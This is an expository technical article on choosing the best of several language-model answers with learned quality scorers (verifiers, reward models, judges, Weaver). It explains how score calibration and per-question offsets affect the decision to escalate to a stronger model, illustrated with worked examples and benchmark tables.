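# Selecting the best of several language-model answers with a learned quality predictor, and how calibration affects escalation to stronger models

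## The problem and its terms

A large language model builds its answer piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution. The same model can therefore answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Best-of-n selection takes advantage of this variation by sampling n answers to one question, scoring each with a second model trained to predict quality, and returning the answer with the highest score. If even that answer scores poorly, the system can discard it and use a stronger, more expensive model.

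### From question to returned answer

The process runs in four steps.

1. A language model answers the question n times. Each of the n answers is a *candidate*.
2. A *scorer* reads the question together with one candidate and outputs a number meant to track that candidate's quality or its chance of being correct. It does this for all n.
3. A *selector* returns one candidate. The usual rule is to take the highest score, but "selector" covers any rule for choosing, including rules that use no scorer.
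4. The system compares the score of the returned candidate with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the user gets the answer. If it falls short, the question goes to a stronger model, a step known as *escalation*.

Let q be the question, a₁ to aₙ the candidates and s(q, a) the score. Selection picks the candidate with the largest score, and the system accepts it if that score is at least the threshold τ. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines selection in the same way, and its definition applies whether the scorer is a reward model trained on ratings or a general language model prompted to judge.

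A *cascade* tries several models in order, cheapest first, using a rule to accept each answer or escalate to the next model. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) distinguishes cascades from *routers*, which also divide questions among models but choose the model before any answer exists.

The four steps above combine selection and escalation, which began separately. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions to each grade-school problem and returned the one that a trained verifier rated most likely to be correct. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger, but they had no stronger model to escalate to. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, used a learned score to decide whether to keep a cheap model's answer or call the next model, taking only one answer from each. *Smart Model Routing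 for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) credits them with the first cascade of this kind for commercial language models.

### One hundred questions, eight candidates each

An invented example helps define the remaining terms. A system receives 100 questions and generates eight candidate answers to each. Of the 800 candidates, 40% are correct, so picking one at random for each question would give about 40 correct answers. For 80 of the questions, at least one of the eight candidates is correct. The selector picks a correct candidate for 60 questions.

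*Coverage*, also written pass@n (here pass@8), is the share of questions with at least one correct candidate, 80% in this example. No selector's accuracy can exceed coverage, because a selector can only return a candidate already in the pool. The *selection gap* is coverage minus the selector's accuracy, here 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points.

On 20 of the 40 questions that the system gets wrong, a correct candidate was present but the selector chose a wrong one, so a better scorer could have corrected these errors. On the other 20, all eight candidates were wrong, so no scorer would have helped, and those questions need more samples or a different model. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, expresses the probability of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the selector picks a correct one given that one exists. In the example, that is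 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) uses the term recovery for the share of the possible improvement that a selector delivers. Recovery is the selector's gain over a random pick, divided by the gain from perfect selection. For example, if a random pick gets 40 questions right and a perfect selector gets 80, a selector that gets 60 has a recovery of one half.

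Coverage is only 80% because questions differ in difficulty. If every candidate had an independent 40% chance of being correct, all eight would fail with probability 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%, and coverage would exceed 98%. Suppose instead that the model has no chance on 20 questions and a 50% chance per attempt on the other 80. The average is still 40%, but eight attempts solve nearly all of the 80 and none of the 20, so coverage is just under 80%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for a given average success rate, any spread in difficulty lowers coverage. The effect is large in real data. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the competition-mathematics set MATH 27% of the time on average. With equal difficulty, ten attempts would cover 96% of the problems. The measured rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves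 44 of the 128 problems.

Researchers rarely estimate coverage from a single draw of n candidates, since the result would depend too much on luck. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew a larger number N of candidates per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed the chance that a random subset of k contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), averaged over problems,

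where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. With three correct candidates among eight, for instance, pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or about 64%.

The oldest alternative to a learned scorer is *majority vote*, also known as self-consistency, which returns the most common answer among the candidates, even if fewer than half of them give it. Suppose that eight candidates for one question give 12 four times, 15 three times and 9 once, and the right answer is 15. The question counts towards coverage, but the vote returns 12. As Bay and Yearick point out, more sampling doesn't help if the proportions hold, because the vote becomes more likely to return the model's most common answer. A scorer that rates the 15s above the 12s would get the question right. Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers or multiple-choice letters but impractical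 for free-form text such as a letter of condolence.

Papers use different terms for the selection gap. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call coverage minus selector accuracy the "generation-verification gap", and Bay and Yearick call the gap between coverage and selection an "identifiability gap". But *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses "generation-verification gap" for a gain, the amount by which selected answers beat single ones. In the example, the shortfall (80 − 60) and the gain (60 − 40) both happen to be 20 points. "Selection gap" refers only to the shortfall of selector accuracy from coverage.

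### Why the scorer has to be learned

If a program could tell for certain whether a candidate is correct, we could run it on all n candidates and return any one that passes, and the selection gap would be zero. Such programs exist for some tasks. Lean, a proof assistant, verifies formal mathematical proofs, and unit tests run code and compare its output with the expected output. Brown and colleagues found that with tools like these, extra coverage turns directly into solved problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues that come with tests, one model solved 15.9% of issues with one sample and 56% with 250. But on mathematics word problems, where they selected answers by vote or by reward model, accuracy stopped improving far below coverage.

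Even exact checkers have limits. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that Lean cannot process every mathematical proof. Test suites are finite, so a faulty program can pass them. Benchmarks have answer keys, but people generally ask a model a question because they don't have the answer. Human reviewers can judge almost anything, but they are too slow and expensive to review eight candidates per question.

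No program can check the answers to most everyday requests. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a large sample of messages from consumer accounts and found that only 4.2% concerned computer programming, while practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up nearly 80%. A test suite can't check a training plan or a tactful email. The proportions depend on the product, and the same paper cites a figure of 33% for programming in work-related conversations with Claude, so exact checks matter more for a coding assistant than for a general chatbot. Still, the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) concludes that no program can verify correctness for the "vast majority of real-world tasks".

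Sampling more candidates does not remove the need for a way to recognise the right one. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this precise with a family of tasks in which a hidden parameter determines the right action. A selector with no information about the parameter cannot reliably beat chance across all possible cases, even with unlimited samples. That information has to come from running code, checking a proof or a constraint, or using a learned reviewer that captures something relevant to the task. Where mechanical checks are unavailable, selection depends on the learned reviewer, which makes mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe the scores of such reviewers as noisy and inconsistent, with many wrong answers accepted.

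### Two questions about one score

The system uses the predictor's scores twice. It first selects the highest-scoring of several candidate answers to the same question. It then compares that answer's score with a fixed threshold to decide whether to return the answer or escalate to a stronger model. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, but escalation also depends on their scale because the same threshold applies to every question.

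A system scores three candidate answers to each of two questions and escalates a question if its top score is below 0.6. The candidates score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for question A, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for question B, so the system returns the top candidate for A and escalates B. Subtracting 0.4 from every score for A leaves the same candidate on top, but its score is now 0.5, so the system escalates A too. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) states that shifting scores by any amount that depends only on the question leaves every best-of-n choice unchanged but can change decisions that pool answers across questions. The paper also states that a common way of training reward models leaves this amount unconstrained. It is about filtering training data, but the same arithmetic applies to escalation.

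According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, not just a shift, leaves the expected quality of the best-of-n choice unchanged. Squaring scores between 0 and 1, for example, alters no choice. It would affect escalation, since an answer at 0.7 drops to 0.49 and misses the threshold of 0.6, but squaring the threshold too restores the original decisions. Resetting the threshold on questions with known answers can correct a distortion that applies equally to all questions, but not one that varies from question to question, because no single threshold fits them all.

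Thresholds can differ widely between models in the same cascade. Chen and colleagues describe a cascade for classifying financial headlines that kept the first model's answer only if it scored above 0.96, but kept the second model's answer if it scored above 0.37. It would therefore reject an answer scored 0.5 from the first model but accept one with the same score from the second. These thresholds were chosen to optimise accuracy within a budget, so they should not be read as requiring 96% certainty at one stage and 37% at the next. Reading a score as a probability requires *calibration*, which means, for example, that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct.

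A scorer can be excellent at one of the two tasks and useless at the other. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A scorer gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but they cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

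The same thing can happen with the 100 questions if the model always fails on 20 of them and has an even chance on each attempt at the rest. A scorer that gives 0 to every candidate on those 20 questions and 0.5 to every other candidate is calibrated, and the system can use its scores to identify the 20 questions to hand over immediately. But selecting answers by these scores is no better than picking at random, which gets 40 questions right on average. Another scorer might always rank a correct candidate first when there is one, but use a scale that varies arbitrarily between questions. The system would then get all 80 covered questions right, but it could not reliably use the scores to identify its 20 wrong answers.

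Real scorers show milder versions of this split. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four ways of extracting a confidence score from a model and found that the best-calibrated one was the least useful for choosing among answers to the same question. Landesberg asked GPT-5 to grade four candidates for each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its grades correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 over the whole set but only 0.27 within single prompts, and choosing by grade recovered just 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. Part of the loss came from ties, because the judge used only about 20 distinct grades and the choice between tied candidates was random. The rest arose because about 74% of the variance in grades was between prompts, which can inform a decision to escalate but cannot help to choose among the four candidates.

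## How quality predictors are trained and what their scores mean

A score's meaning depends on how the scorer was trained. The main kinds of scorer differ in their inputs and training data.

| Scorer | Reads | Learns from | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier | Question and finished answer | Answers labelled correct or wrong | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Preference reward model | Question and finished answer | Pairs of answers with the better one marked | A number with no fixed range |
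| Process reward model | Question and answer up to some step | Labels on single steps | A number from 0 to 1 per step |
| Prompted judge | Question, answer and written instructions | Nothing specific to the task | A verdict or grade |
| Light scorer | Internal values of the model that wrote the answer | Answers labelled correct or wrong, or nothing | One number |
| Pairwise ranker | Question and two answers | Which of the two is better | A preference between them |

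### Verifiers: correct or wrong

To train an outcome verifier, developers take questions with known solutions, have a model answer each one several times, and label each candidate 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if wrong. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier for grade-school mathematics on such labels. The label depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct.

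The usual training loss is cross-entropy. For a score f between 0 and 1 and a label y, it is

−y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f).

A correct answer scored 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the cross-entropy loss, and one scored 0.1 adds about 2.3. If the scorer gives every answer in a group the same score f, and a share p of those answers is correct, the group's average loss is lowest when f = p. Training with this loss therefore pushes the score towards the probability that an answer is correct, at least on questions that resemble the training questions.

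### Reward models: which answer is better

An email has no answer key, but a person can still say which of two drafts is better. Preference reward models learn from such comparisons, usually through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Let r(q, y) be the score of answer y to question q. The probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(q, y₁) − r(q, y₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

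Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The training loss, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) sets it out, is the average over all pairs of

−log σ(r(q, preferred) − r(q, rejected)).

Now add a constant c(q) to the score of every answer to question q. The difference becomes

[r(q, preferred) + c(q)] − [r(q, rejected) + c(q)] = r(q, preferred) − r(q, rejected).

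Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a question doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels. Each question can have its own constant, so training on 10,000 questions leaves 10,000 constants undetermined.

Suppose two answers to question A score 5 and 3, and two answers to question B score −1 and −3. The model predicts an 88% preference for the higher-scored answer in both cases. Adding 6 to both of B's scores would make them 5 and 3 without changing the loss. The comparisons therefore contain no information about whether A's best answer is better than B's, even though the scores of those two answers differ by 6.

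*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that Bradley-Terry scores, where they exist, are unique only up to an additive constant. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes the constant by requiring the scores to sum to zero. The choice of constant causes no trouble when all the items compete with one another, as players in a league do. A reward model, however, compares only answers to the same question, so the constant can differ from one question to the next.

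In practice, one neural network produces all the scores, so similar questions probably get similar constants, and scores may be roughly comparable across questions. But the loss does not encourage this, and the constant could instead depend on the question's topic or wording.

Training on comparisons between answers to different questions would help make scores comparable across questions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not require both answers to come from the same prompt. It also shows that, if scores are normally distributed, the scores of two answers tend to differ more when the answers come from different prompts, which makes the pair easier to label correctly. With such a pair, the difference between the two questions' constants, c(q₁) − c(q₂), stays in the loss. Enough of these pairs would fix the constants relative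 to one another, leaving one unknown constant for the whole dataset, which a single threshold can account for.

A score learned from raters' comparisons measures preference, not correctness, since a rater can prefer the better of two wrong answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* notes that a habitual preference for familiar formats or concise answers fits the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly, so the score reflects that habit as well as real quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* concludes that uses such as routing need an extra step to convert rewards into probabilities.

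The formula also assumes that one number per answer can explain all the preferences. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, A's score is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's, so the formula predicts that raters prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no set of scores fits all three rates exactly, and training produces a compromise.

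### Scoring step by step

A long solution can go wrong at one step, and a label on the final answer does not show which. Process reward models learn from labels on individual steps. People can label each step as sound or faulty, or a language model can finish the solution from that step many times, with the share of completions that reach the correct answer used as the label. If 6 of 8 completions are correct, the step's label is 0.75. The loss is again typically cross-entropy, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues list for all the process reward models they used.

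Human and automatic labels can disagree. A step with an arithmetic slip gets a high automatic label if the model usually corrects the slip in its completions. The automatic label is low for a sound step towards a method that the model cannot carry out.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) interprets the score as the probability that continuing from this step leads to a correct final answer. That probability depends on which model continues, but the scorer isn't told which model that is. A half-finished solution might have a 90% chance with a strong model and 30% with a weak one, yet it gets the same score in both cases. Park and colleagues found that the scores were often too high, especially for weaker models and unfamiliar, harder problems. Recalibration can reduce this error.

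To rank finished answers, a system has to turn the step scores into one number, such as the last score, the lowest or the product. The choice affects the ranking, because multiplying favours short solutions even when their steps are no better. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.77 for a five-step solution and 0.60 for a ten-step one.

### Judges

A judge follows written instructions and is not trained for the task. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' experiments, judges typically wrote some reasoning and then gave a verdict of 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. A single verdict per answer can't rank two candidates that both get 1. For comparison, the researchers also tested multi-agent verification, which prompts several judges to check different aspects of an answer and counts the approvals.

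*Weak Discriminative Verification Enables Strong Test-time Scaling* contrasts "generative" verifiers, which use a lot of compute to write out their reasoning, with "discriminative" ones, which output a score directly and use far less.

A small set of labels can still improve a judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 250 labelled examples to search automatically for better judge instructions. This raised the judges' precision, the share of approved answers that are correct, by an average of 3.8%, often because the judges approved fewer wrong answers. But a grade of 8 out of 10 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of being correct, because nothing in the prompt enforces that match. A judge's grades therefore need checking against real outcomes before anyone treats them as probabilities.

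### Reading the answering model's own values

The scorers above process the answer from scratch. A cheaper approach uses values that the answering model has already computed while writing. A common confidence measure takes the k most likely tokens (words or parts of words) at position i, with probabilities P₁ to P_k, and averages their negative logarithms:

C(i) = −(1/k) × [log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log P_k].

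With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0.69, while 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.31. The score of an answer is the average of C over all its positions or only some, such as those in the final part. This score needs no labels or training, but it measures only how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one continuation, and they can be highly concentrated on a wrong one. *SCATR* (Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) found that measures of this type often performed close to random selection.

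SCATR trains a small scorer on the language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces at every token. It uses the second-to-last layer's hidden state at the answer's last token, when the model has processed the entire answer. Shyamal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem, typically for a few hundred problems, and labelled each answer by checking its final result or running tests. They then used these labels to train a network with 2 to 7 million parameters to map each hidden state to a score between 0 and 1. Scoring an answer took about 0.2 milliseconds, compared with 25 to 137 milliseconds for a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters.

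The C in SCATR stands for "calibrated", which here means that developers fit a separate scorer to each answering model. The scores themselves are not calibrated probabilities, because the loss is a weighted cross-entropy. It multiplies the term for correct answers by w, the number of wrong training answers divided by the number of correct ones. For answers that are correct with probability p, the loss is then lowest at

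f = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

If 80% of the training answers are correct, w is 0.25, and an answer with a true probability of 0.8 ideally gets a score of 0.5. Unlike the constants in Bradley-Terry scores, this distortion is the same for every question, so it doesn't change any ranking. Dividing the odds f / (1 − f) by w removes it.

Other scorers use the same kind of input. *Language Ranker* (2025) needs fewer than 0.5 million trainable parameters, compared with 176 million for a reward model adapted from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues score individual reasoning steps from internal states, which needs less computation than using process reward models. In *Hidden States as Early Signals*, Liang, Huang and colleagues score steps this way while the answers are still incomplete,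 and drop the least promising answers when the processor's memory fills up. All of these scorers need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an interface usually do not give customers.

### Comparing two answers at a time

SCATR also needs a separate scorer for each answering model, which makes it awkward to use on a pool of answers from different models. Jiang, Ren and Lin published LLM-Blender, an early system for such pools, in 2023 and tested it on answers from eleven open models. Its ranker reads the question and two candidate answers and predicts which is better, so it can pick up small differences that rating each answer separately might miss. The training labels came from automatic measures of how closely each answer matched a reference answer, and the loss was a form of cross-entropy.

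To rank a whole pool, the system compares every pair in both orders, adds up each candidate's margins, and passes the top few to another model that merges them into a new answer. Eight candidates require 8 × 7 = 56 comparisons instead of eight ratings. The ranker may place A above B, B above C and C above A, so its predictions need not fit a single scale, though adding up the margins still produces an order. But each candidate's total depends on which others are in the pool, and one answer ranks first even if all eight are wrong, so the totals are a poor basis for deciding when to escalate.

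### Working backwards from the answer

In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) trained a second language model to reconstruct the reasoning from the question and the answer. A candidate's score is the average log-probability per token that this inverse model assigns to the candidate's written reasoning, given the question and the candidate's own answer. Computing the score takes one pass through the network and does not require the true answer.

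Korman first trained the inverse model only to make the reasoning of correct candidates probable. This worked badly. The reasoning is much longer than the answer, and the model learned to largely ignore the answer. Korman therefore sampled 32 candidates per question, kept the questions with both correct and wrong ones, and added a loss term:

max(m − (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋), 0).

Here ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the average scores of the correct and wrong candidate answers to the question, and m is a margin, set to 1. The term is zero when ℓ₊ is at least m higher than ℓ₋.

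Adding a constant to all scores for one question doesn't change this term, just as it doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. The other part of the loss limits the scale, because the probabilities of all possible texts must sum to one. But that part also ties the score to how predictable the reasoning is, which can vary between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness.

A common threshold still worked in Korman's tests on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target, for example 5 × 7 + 2 × 3 = 41. Accepting the first candidate that scored above the threshold took about four draws and was almost as accurate as choosing the best of 32. This is weak evidence for a product that receives many kinds of question, because all Countdown puzzles have the same form. A program can also check a Countdown answer without a learned verifier, by evaluating the expression.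 On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the verifier did about as well as majority vote. Korman suggests that results on the two tasks generally differ because a Countdown answer is a whole expression and reveals much of the solution, while a GSM8K answer is a single number.

### Weaver: combining many weak scorers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 imperfect scorers, a mix of reward models and judges. They reported that a simple average works poorly because the scorers differ widely in accuracy. Learning a weight for each scorer ordinarily takes many labelled answers, but their system, Weaver, estimates the weights mostly from unlabelled ones.

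Weaver first turns every score into a yes-or-no vote. Judges already output 0 or 1. Weaver rescales each reward model's outputs to run from 0 to 1 and counts a score above a threshold as a yes. A small labelled set, about 1% of the questions, helps to set the thresholds and to estimate what share of all candidates is correct. About half of the reward models that Saad-Falcon and colleagues list use a pairwise ranking loss, so their scores can contain an arbitrary constant for each question. A large constant can push every candidate's score for that question above the threshold. This does not change which candidate wins, but it raises the estimated probability that each one is correct.

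Weaver then discards scorers whose votes are almost always the same. For instance, if between 20% and 80% of all candidates are correct, it drops any scorer whose share of yes votes is outside that range.

The next step is to estimate each remaining scorer's accuracy from how often the scorers agree. Suppose that half of all candidates are correct and that three scorers have accuracies a₁ = 0.9, a₂ = 0.8 and a₃ = 0.6, equally high on correct and wrong candidates. If they err independently, scorers i and j agree with probability

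aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ).

This gives agreement rates of 74% for scorers 1 and 2, 58% for 1 and 3, and 56% for 2 and 3. Anyone can measure these rates without an answer key. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1), which is 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12 for the three pairs. The accuracy of scorer 1 follows:

(2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so 2a₁ − 1 = 0.8 and a₁ = 0.9.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make scorer 1 right only 10% of the time. Agreement alone can't rule this out, so the method has to assume that most scorers do better than chance. This is another reason to discard bad scorers first. Weaver solves the general version, where each scorer has separate accuracies on correct and wrong candidates. It writes an equation for every pair of scorers and finds the accuracies that best fit all the equations.

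These accuracies determine the weights. A yes from a scorer with 90% accuracy multiplies the odds that the candidate is correct by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The factor is 4 for 80% accuracy and 1.5 for 60%, and a no divides the odds by the same factor. If scorer 1 votes yes and the other two vote no, the yes outweighs both noes, giving odds of 9 / (4 × 1.5) = 1.5, or a 60% chance that the candidate is correct. Weaver returns the candidate with the highest probability of being correct.

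Running dozens of large models on every candidate takes a lot of computation, so the last step is distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the large system's output. A model with about 400 million parameters reads the question and a candidate and learns to predict Weaver's probability, with cross-entropy as the loss. It kept over 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for scoring by 99.97%, and the total computation, including generating the candidates, by 97.3%. This result came from training on 80% of a benchmark's questions and testing on the rest. With only 5% for training, the small model did no better on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, than taking the first answer. The small model is therefore specialized for one kind of question, and developers would probably have to retrain it for another.

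### Do the scorers err independently?

Weaver's estimates depend on the assumption that, once we know whether a candidate is correct, one scorer's vote tells us nothing more about another's. To see what happens when this fails, replace scorer 2 in the example with an exact copy of scorer 1. The two agree 100% of the time, and each agrees with scorer 3 on 58% of candidates. The same calculation now gives

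(2a₁ − 1)² = 1 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 1, so a₁ = 1.

Two copies of a scorer that is right 90% of the time look infallible, because the method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report a low average correlation between their scorers' outputs, about 0.03, as a sign of diversity. This figure does not test the independence assumption, because they computed it over correct and wrong candidates together. Two scorers with independent errors and accuracies of 90% and 80% should correlate at 0.48 in the example, because both track correctness. A correlation near zero could therefore also mean that many of the scorers track correctness weakly. Testing the assumption would require measuring the correlation separately among correct and wrong candidates. Saad-Falcon and colleagues themselves attribute the shrinking benefit of additional scorers to "correlated biases on hard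 examples".

Direct measurements on other judges show strong dependence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is

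k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Voting reached 72% accuracy, while independent judges with the same error rates would reach about 94%. Kohli also tried weighting by known accuracy and Dawid-Skene, an older method that also infers accuracy from agreement, but neither closed more than 11% of the gap.

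Adding scorers improved Weaver's selections by up to 8.5% over the best single scorer, whereas in Kohli's tests the best judge matched or beat the panel. Weaver's mix of reward models and judges may be more varied than a panel of judges alone. An average can also hide where an extra scorer helps. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that an independent signal may help mainly on a small group of questions where one vote could change the outcome.

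Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that a rule that assumes judges are independent can keep making a fixed share of errors however many judges it uses, even when every judge beats chance. This happens because the judges sometimes agree on the wrong verdict, and the rule treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. In these cases, a rule that models the dependence makes almost no errors once there are enough judges. If the judges depend on one another in the same way for correct and wrong answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but its weights differ from those used under independence.

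Selection may therefore still work when the votes are quite dependent, because it only needs to rank the answers correctly. Dependence distorts the probabilities more easily. Even if Weaver used the correct accuracy of 90% for each of the two copies in the example, two yes votes would multiply the odds by 9 × 9 = 81 and give a probability of 98.8%, when the evidence supports only 90%. The distilled model would then be trained on these inflated probabilities.

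## How often selectors find the correct answer

Judging a selector requires four figures for the same questions: the accuracy of a single sample, of the majority vote and of the selector, and the coverage. A selector that picks a correct answer 70% of the time has done well if a random candidate is right 40% of the time and coverage is 72%, but badly if those figures are 68% and 92%.

### Coverage keeps rising after selection levels off

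In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, kept growing as they increased the number of samples over four orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase often added a similar number of percentage points. When no program could check the answers, majority voting and reward models stopped improving after several hundred samples.

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of voting levels off, because with enough samples the vote returns the model's most probable answer. A weighted vote, which adds up the scores of the candidates that gave each answer, also has a limit, but a higher one if the reward model is better than random. In the earlier example, eight candidates gave 12 four times, 15 three times and 9 once, and 15 was correct. If the 12s score 0.4 on average and the 15s score 0.6, the totals are 1.6 and 1.8, so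 the weighted vote picks 15. If the 15s average only 0.5, their total is 1.5 and the weighted vote picks 12, and adding more samples in the same proportions doesn't change the result.

Coverage can keep rising for much longer than the accuracy of a vote, because a correct answer counts toward coverage even if the model gives it only once in 1,000 attempts. The selection gap of a vote therefore tends to widen with more samples. Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted curves to their results on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The coverage curve rises from 81% at 100 samples to 88% at 1,000, while the curve for the vote levels off at 47%. Taking ten times as many samples widens the gap by about seven points and barely improves the vote's accuracy.

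### How much Weaver recovers

The same researchers compared selectors on 100 answers per question from the open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. MATH500 contains competition math problems, and the two MMLU sets contain exam questions from many subjects. All figures are percentages of questions.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
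| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Top reward model on a public leaderboard | 78.2 | 49.7 | 86.0 | 77.0 | 72.7 |
| Plain average of the top ten | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| Coverage | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

Perfect selection would raise accuracy 23.5 points above that of a single sample. The vote adds 3.8 points (16% of the possible gain), the leading reward model adds 4.3 (18%), and Weaver, the weighted combination of 33 scorers, adds 19.3 (82%). The selection gap, which is the remaining shortfall from perfect selection, is 19.7 points for the vote and 4.2 for Weaver.

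Results with smaller models were much weaker. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the answering model and scorers of at most 8 billion parameters, a single sample averaged 47.2%, the vote 57.2% and Weaver 70.0%, while coverage was 97.4%. Weaver still improved on a single sample by more than twice as much as the vote did, but it remained 27.4 points below coverage.

Some of that gap probably comes from lucky guesses. The small model had higher coverage than the large one on all four benchmarks, even though its single answers were far less accurate. On GPQA Diamond, the small model had 95.2% coverage and 28.3% single-sample accuracy, against 81.0% and 42.9% for the large model. GPQA questions have four options, so 100 random guesses would almost certainly include the right letter. A model that spreads its answers widely will pick some correct letters by luck, and a scorer that reads the reasoning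 has no good reason to prefer those answers. MMLU questions are also multiple-choice. Coverage is a more meaningful ceiling on MATH500, where the model has to produce the answer itself, and the small model's gap with Weaver was still 19.2 points on that benchmark.

#### Which scorer to trust

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report a gap of up to 37.5 points between the best and worst individual scorers, though their breakdown by benchmark includes a gap of 40.7 points, for the small models on GPQA. This spread helps explain why averaging the ten top-ranked reward models barely improved on a single sample.

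Learning a weight for each scorer from a full set of labels beat plain averaging by up to 11.2 points, but deployed systems lack those labels. When the researchers reduced the labelled share to 1%, or five to ten questions per benchmark, the accuracy of these supervised combinations dropped by 20.1% on average. On MATH500, logistic regression, a standard way to learn such weights, reached only 70.5% with 1% of the labels, compared with 78.0% for returning the first answer without any scoring. Weaver avoids most of this loss because it estimates its weights mainly from unlabelled answers.

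Combining scorers helped more in some subjects than in others. On MATH500, the best single reward model reached 94.4%, one point above Weaver, so a developer who knew which model to pick would not have needed to combine scorers. On GPQA Diamond, the best reward model reached 58.4% and the best judge 61.1%, both well below Weaver's 72.1%.

### One pool of causal questions, seven ways to choose

Most benchmarks have one correct answer per question, which favours voting. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) tested selectors on questions that can have several. Each question includes a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which. A typical task is to name a set of variables that leaves two others statistically unrelated when held fixed. Several sets may work, so the votes for correct answers can be split among them, and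 a single wrong answer can get the most votes.

Three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 126 such problems in repeated runs, with eight candidate answers per run. This gave 1,111 pools of candidates, and every selector chose from the same pools.

| Selector | Correct | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 24.8% | 0% |
| Judge | 27.4% | 10% |
| Answering model's own confidence | 30.1% | 20% |
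| Reward model | 30.5% | 21% |
| Majority vote | 30.9% | 23% |
| Symbolic checker | 42.1% | 64% |
| Coverage | 51.8% | 100% |

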